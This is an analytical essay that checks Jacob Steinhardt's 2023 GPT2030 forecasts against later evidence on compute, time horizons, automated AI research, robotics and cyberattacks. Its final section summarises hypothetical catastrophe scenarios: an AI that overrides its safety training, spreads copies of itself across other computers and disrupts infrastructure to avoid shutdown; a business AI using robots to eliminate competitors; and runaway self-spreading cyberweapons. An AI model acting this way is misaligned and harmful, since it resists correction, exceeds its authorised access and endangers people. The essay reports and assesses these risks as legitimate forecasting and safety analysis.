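
The 2.4 months is harder to justify. Steinhardt divided a year by 5 because each copy would think at 5 times human speed. But 1.8 million copies at that speed need five times as many tokens per second as 1.8 million copies at human speed, and making each copy faster does not increase the total number of tokens the cluster can produce per second. The overhang is the work a cluster could do in the time it took to train the model, so finishing that work in 2.4 months requires a cluster that could repeat the whole training run in 2.4 months. Elsewhere in the post, he allowed for training runs of up to 1.2 years, and a cluster that took 1.2 years to train the model would also take 1.2 years to do the work.

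Steinhardt also made a larger, related mistake. He originally wrote that the owner could instead run 360,000 copies at 125 times human speed, with each doing a year's work in 3 days. Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies how quickly AI might accelerate its own development, noticed that this would take more compute than the owner had. At k = 5, total throughput falls to a fifth, and each copy uses 25 times as much of it as before. The number of copies therefore has to be divided by 125, from 1.8 million to 14,400, but Steinhardt had divided it only by 5. He corrected his post, but a copy on LessWrong kept the old number. Given how much throughput real systems lose when they speed up, even 14,400 is probably too high for ordinary chips.

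The main estimate has held up better than these details. Erdil calculated an efficient way to run a model with GPT-4's reported design, in which 100 H100 chips serve 213 requests at once, each at 61 tokens a second. At that rate, 100,000 chips would match the thinking of about 1.6 million people. For DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that is cheaper to run, the same calculation gives 6.4 million. Long inputs or a much larger model would lower both figures.

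Clusters are already larger than that. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, was planned to have 400,000 to 500,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in 2026. Even if each chip performed no better than an H100, 400,000 of them running a model with GPT-4's design would do 1.8 million human-years of work in about three and a half months. So a company could probably run the workforce Steinhardt forecasts on existing hardware, as long as its model did not need much more compute to run than GPT-4.

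### Is training compute on course?

The Abilene site should be big enough for a training run of about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOPs, 40% of what Steinhardt expected for 2030. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum analysis, estimates that systems costing $140 billion each could support runs of about 5 × 10²⁸ by 2028, if companies build them. That is five times Steinhardt's figure, two years earlier than he forecast. By his square-root rule, a run that large would raise the overhang from 1.8 million to about 4 million human-years. At 40% of their peak speed, such systems would complete the run in a little over three months, so his estimate of 2.4 months for the work may be roughly right.

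These are estimates of what hardware could do, but a company may prefer to use its chips for serving customers or for several smaller models. Growth in training compute would also slow once spending stopped rising. *Slowdown After 2028* projects 3.55-fold annual growth while budgets expand, but only 1.4-fold from cheaper chips alone.

Steinhardt's estimate was already lower than some other forecasters'. Holden Karnofsky, following Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on AI timelines, had estimated that the compute used to train a human-level model could run 100 million copies for a year. His estimate assumed a training run of 10³⁰ FLOPs, a hundred times the size of Steinhardt's. Steinhardt's rule would give about 18 million copies for a run of that size, so the different compute projections explain only part of the gap. Davidson's 2023 estimate was also higher. Steinhardt guessed that the difference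 came mainly from how he had accounted for text running out.

### Learning from a million conversations

Copies of a model have identical parameters, so what one copy learns can improve all of them. Steinhardt credits this argument to the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Each copy calculates how its parameters should change from its own experience. A central server averages these changes and applies the result to every copy. People can't combine what they learn this way, so they have to teach each other.

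Averaging a change over more examples makes it more reliable, but once the average is accurate enough, further examples add little. McCandlish and colleagues (2018) showed how to estimate this point, called the critical batch size. Below it, a developer can spread the learning over more copies with little waste. Batches in the millions were already routine in 2023, so Steinhardt did not expect a million copies to be too many.

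Steinhardt estimated the million copies in two ways. If a 1.2-year training run used 1.8 million human-years of compute, the organisation must have enough chips to run 1.5 million copies at human speed. He also started from ChatGPT's 13 million daily users in January 2023, who each received a few minutes of text, or about 50,000 person-days in total per day. With 20 times as many users, roughly 250 million, the total would be a million person-days. He got his figure of 2,500 years of learning per day from this total. Neither estimate includes the fivefold speed-up, so he was cautious in that respect.

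The argument is weakest in assuming that experience leads to learning. A LessWrong reader objected that a person with 2,500 years to learn would look for gaps in their knowledge, follow up difficult questions and connect one subject with another, while a model answering users does none of this. The model also sees a skewed sample of problems, since people tend to ask about things they expect it to do well. The objection seems right for a chatbot that only reacts to requests, but it is less of a problem for mathematics or programming, where a developer can set millions of copies to work on problems they currently fail at.

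In a comment on rosehadshar's post, Davidson raised a different problem, that models learn much less from each example than people do. He estimated that a human brain performs about 10²⁴ FLOPs by the age of 30, roughly a twentieth of the compute used to train GPT-4. He also expected some learning to require long chains of thought that copies cannot split up, or experiments that take a fixed amount of time. But he accepted the comparison with human-years for work that produces knowledge others can use, such as scientific papers.

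The difference in data is even larger. *The data black hole at the center of AI* estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens before adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. Bigger models would not close the gap, because size and data contribute separately to a model's errors in the Chinchilla scaling law. Even an infinitely large model would still need about a tenth of the data to reach the same performance.

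A million copies at 500 tokens a minute would process 720 billion tokens a day. If they learned from live use as inefficiently as models learn in training, they would need two weeks to collect 10 trillion tokens, and more than four months to collect 100 trillion. They would still improve remarkably fast, but far more slowly than the equivalent of 2,500 years of human study every day. The inefficiency may matter less commercially than it seems because, as *The data black hole at the center of AI* points out, a company pays to teach a skill once and can then use it in billions of sessions.

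Teaching skills this way works best when many customers need the same ones. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) describes a biologist whose work includes deciding whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that one could easily train a model to do this. But other laboratories prepare their slides differently, and a human worker can adjust without a new training programme. Pooled learning from live use would be most valuable for small, local skills like this one.

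When GPT-5 launched in 2025, AI systems still did not learn as they worked. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told journalists that artificial general intelligence would arrive when AI systems could learn continuously. Companies can already run the million copies in Steinhardt's fourth prediction. It is harder to get those copies to learn as they work, which Steinhardt assumed in his calculation that they would do.

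## Autonomy, misuse and misalignment: predictions from judgement and scenarios

Steinhardt named three obstacles to using copies of GPT2030 as a workforce: its lack of autonomy, its uneven skills, and the cost of collecting data from the outside world. Autonomy matters because a company gains little from a million copies of a model if each one needs correcting every few minutes. Steinhardt relied on his own judgement for what he wrote about autonomy and for most of what he wrote about robots and misuse.

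### How long a model can work alone

In 2023 a model could write a few thousand tokens of reasoning before it got stuck and its output deteriorated. Steinhardt guessed that GPT2030 would run for several human-equivalent days before someone had to reset or steer it. At 5 times human speed, a person would have to check in every few hours.

The closest measurement is the time horizon, which METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR times skilled people on a set of tasks and gives the same tasks to models. A model's time horizon is how long people take on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, doubling about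 every 3.6 months.

If Steinhardt meant eight-hour working days, 27 hours is already more than three of them. His other calculations use 24-hour days, and METR's trend would reach three of those, or 72 hours, around April 2027. Either way, his guess for 2030 looks too low by this measure.

But METR's number measures how big a task a model can complete, while Steinhardt's measures how long a model can work without going off course. A model might take one hour to finish a task that takes a person 27 hours, or spend a day on something a person does in ten minutes. A 50% success rate is also far below what most employers would want before leaving a worker alone for three days. And METR's longest horizons come from tasks with checkable answers, which don't require a model to work out what an employer really wants.

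Models do much worse on ordinary work. The November instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how the company's researchers use AI agents. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that, without human help, the agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. That suggests a 50% horizon of perhaps two or three hours.

The gap is wider at an 80% success rate. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, converted the best models' general benchmark scores into METR-style horizons and got 26.7 hours for September. This was 133 times OpenAI's estimate for its own work and 177 times Google's, which implies real horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. Naam discusses several objections, including that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible and that Anthropic's models may be far ahead of the others. These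 could shrink the gap, but they would have to explain a factor of more than 100 to close it.

METR's trend is more reliable than its individual horizon estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a plausible systematic error could make the horizons themselves too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. A horizon estimated at 27 hours could then be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

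Even specialists have found the horizons hard to predict. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast a median of 24 hours for the end of the year. By March, a new model had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra thought her forecast was much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). November's 27 hours is close to her original median, although METR had switched to harder tasks by then.

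### Who directs the research

Steinhardt expected models in 2030 to run machine-learning experiments independently and write up the results. Graduate students and research scientists would choose the experiments and judge the results. A student might then have the resources that a professor with several strong students had in 2023.

OpenAI described nearly this arrangement in September 2026, in the first instalment of *Research acceleration* (2026). It announced that it had built an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reports the company's estimate that agents do three days of work for every day its researchers do. This resembles a professor with several students,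 though erratic ones. Udinmwen reports that agents passed 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex programming tasks on the software that runs models.

Models are also weaker at judgement, which Steinhardt's forecast left to people. METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR now rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, so the division of labour that Steinhardt predicted for 2030 may be out of date by then.

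### Robots

Steinhardt expected slower progress in robotics, because physical training data is expensive and evolution has made people very good at handling objects. He gave a 40% chance that a general-purpose model in 2030 could assemble a scale-replica Ferrari by itself, a task he took from a Metaculus question.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) describes a trial in which a humanoid robot picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate. General-purpose language models are less dependable. Artificial Analysis had them control a simulated humanoid in *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), and the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts.

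Building a model car takes many small steps in a row. A robot that succeeded at each of 50 steps 96% of the time but could not fix its mistakes would finish only 13% of its cars. One that noticed and corrected its errors would do much better. With more than three years left, 40% still seems reasonable.

### The argument about timelines

LessWrong's moderators curated the post, selecting it for the forum's readers. They praised it for being concrete and wanted someone to explore what the world would look like with about a million hours of thinking available on demand.

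Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, started the main exchange in the comments. He argued that if GPT2030 would greatly speed up AI research, a model from 2027 should already speed it up substantially, so GPT2030's abilities would arrive before 2030. Steinhardt had extended past rates of progress without allowing for this feedback. Another commenter thought that leaving it out made the forecast far too mild.

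The best evidence on this comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Newsroom America summarises its finding as a possible doubling of the company's pace of progress. Outsiders cannot check this properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

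Tom Davidson, who had corrected Steinhardt's arithmetic in 2023, still found the assessment persuasive. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) expects full automation of AI research sooner than he did before. Some economists had argued that extra research labour would achieve little without more computing power for experiments. Davidson thinks a doubling rules out the strong form of that view, but that computing power could become a bottleneck later. So Kokotajlo was probably right that the feedback would start well before 2030, though how strong it will eventually become is much less certain.

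Kokotajlo also predicted that once a model could work reliably for a day on many different tasks, it would very quickly learn to work for weeks, months and years, because the skill of staying on course would carry over. A reply compared the model to an employee, who can keep working for a long time but whose idea of what the manager wants goes out of date within a few days. On this view, longer intervals between check-ins would require better knowledge of the project rather than greater stamina.

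Time horizons have so far doubled at a fairly steady rate, without a sudden jump. This does not refute Kokotajlo, since models are not yet reliable for a day across diverse tasks. It also does not settle whether the reply is right, because the goal in most of METR's tasks stays the same from start to finish.

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, built the feedback into a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. AI Futures' self-assessment, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (early 2026), found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at 58% to 66% of the scenario's pace. For example, the scenario predicted a SWE-Bench Verified score of 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. Most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. At about 65% of the original pace, and with slower growth in computing power and staff, AI Futures'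 model moves the rapid phase to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

*AI 2027* has therefore mostly erred in the opposite direction from Steinhardt, who underestimated how fast models would improve in mathematics and writing speed. But its prediction that AI would be speeding up research on AI software by a factor of 1.9 at the end of 2026 may prove accurate. That figure is close to the possible doubling at Anthropic, if the two measure the same thing.

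Steinhardt's forecast has had a modest influence on this debate. Few later works build on its numbers, and the main one is by Rose Hadshar. She pointed out that the 40 million workers in her comparison would outnumber the world's roughly 30 million software engineers and nearly equal the German labour force. The 2,500 years of learning a day would be a third of what all the world's PhD students learn in a day. A commenter doubted that breakthroughs would increase in proportion to hours worked, which is a fair objection to using such comparisons to forecast scientific progress.

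### Attackers and defenders

Steinhardt considered hacking the most direct way to misuse GPT2030. A model can divide the search for weaknesses into small tasks, easily check whether an attack worked, and practise on public software without touching anyone's system. He expected fast, sophisticated attacks on many targets at once.

Several LessWrong readers thought that AI would help defenders more than attackers. One imagined a defender who spends 10 hours securing a system and an attacker who spends 100 hours looking for flaws, which gives the attacker a chance. If AI raises these figures to 1,000 and 100,000 hours, the attacker has a bigger advantage in hours but a worse chance of success, because a defender with that much time can close most of the gaps and may even prove mathematically that the software is secure.

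Others replied that many organisations run outdated software, and that some manufacturers have no process for updating the devices they sell. Attackers can also adopt a new technique faster than a large company can replace an old component. A compromise view was that AI would help unskilled attackers first and defenders later, once developers routinely used it to check their code. Some commenters wanted AI companies to give defenders access to new models first.

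Events in autumn 2026 resembled the first half of that compromise. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to better ones. The agency considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not a new kind of attack, and thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

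This supports Steinhardt's argument about speed and scale more than his expectation of sophisticated attacks. It also suggests that defenders' main problem is still to apply the protections they already have.

### Manipulation

Steinhardt also worried that a model could become much better than any human at manipulating people. Con artists improve by practising on hundreds of victims, and a model talking to a million people at once could learn from 114 years of conversation every hour.

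He thought such a model could also write news articles that swayed public opinion. The argument depends on his fourth prediction, that copies of a model can share what they learn from their conversations.

### Misalignment and the four scenarios

The 2023 post did not discuss misalignment, the possibility that an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. Kokotajlo called the subject "conspicuously absent". He expected GPT2030 to understand its own situation and to pursue goals when connected to the right software, and asked why that would not make it a powerful adversary of humanity.

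That autumn, in *Intrinsic drives and extrinsic misuse*, Steinhardt (2023) argued that misuse and misalignment make each other worse. His central idea is the unwanted drive, a consistent pattern of behaviour that pushes the world towards an outcome nobody asked for. Training can produce such a drive by accident. For example, a model rewarded for finding useful information may come to seek information even when it should stop. More computers would help it find more, so it also has a reason to acquire them. He compared such a system to a virus because it can copy itself and is therefore hard to contain.

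In a companion post, Steinhardt described four ways a system he called GPT2030++ could lead to catastrophe. He assumed it would have GPT2030's abilities plus human-level planning, decision-making and understanding of how the world works.

1. A user leaves a model collecting facts about physics for weeks. Its drive for information overrides its safety training. It breaks into other computers to run more copies of itself, then disrupts infrastructure so that people cannot shut it down.
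2. Competing companies let AI systems make business decisions and train them to be as ruthless as regulators will tolerate. One company goes too far, and its system uses the household robots it has sold around the world to eliminate its competitors by force.
3. A government trains a model to spread through a particular target's computers. Some copies lose the restriction to that target, infect most of the world's devices and keep defeating attempts to rebuild.
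4. Terrorists steal a model with expert knowledge of biology and spend two years using it to develop a virus deadlier than natural ones.

Steinhardt gave a 3% to 20% chance that something like each scenario would be possible once GPT2030++ existed. This is different from the chance that it would happen. He found the second and third scenarios most plausible, then the first, and the fourth least plausible.

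Steinhardt consulted specialists, whose answers made some of his scenarios look harder to carry out. Two biologists leaned towards thinking that the fourth scenario was infeasible as written, partly because the virus's designers could not test successive versions on people, but they thought other routes might lead to a virus that killed 1% to 10% of the world's population. A security researcher was very unsure how many computers an attack could infect, and thought security had improved since the largest past outbreaks.

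Computer engineers doubted that a large model could run well on ordinary people's machines. They expected it to be about a thousand times less efficient there than on specialised chips and to take at least a second per token, at most an eighth of the speed at which Steinhardt estimates humans think. By his calculation, a few thousand copies would then need about a tenth of all the computing power in the world at the time. The engineers found a takeover of data centres more plausible. Looking into the details of hacking and biology moderately lowered Steinhardt's overall estimate of the risk.
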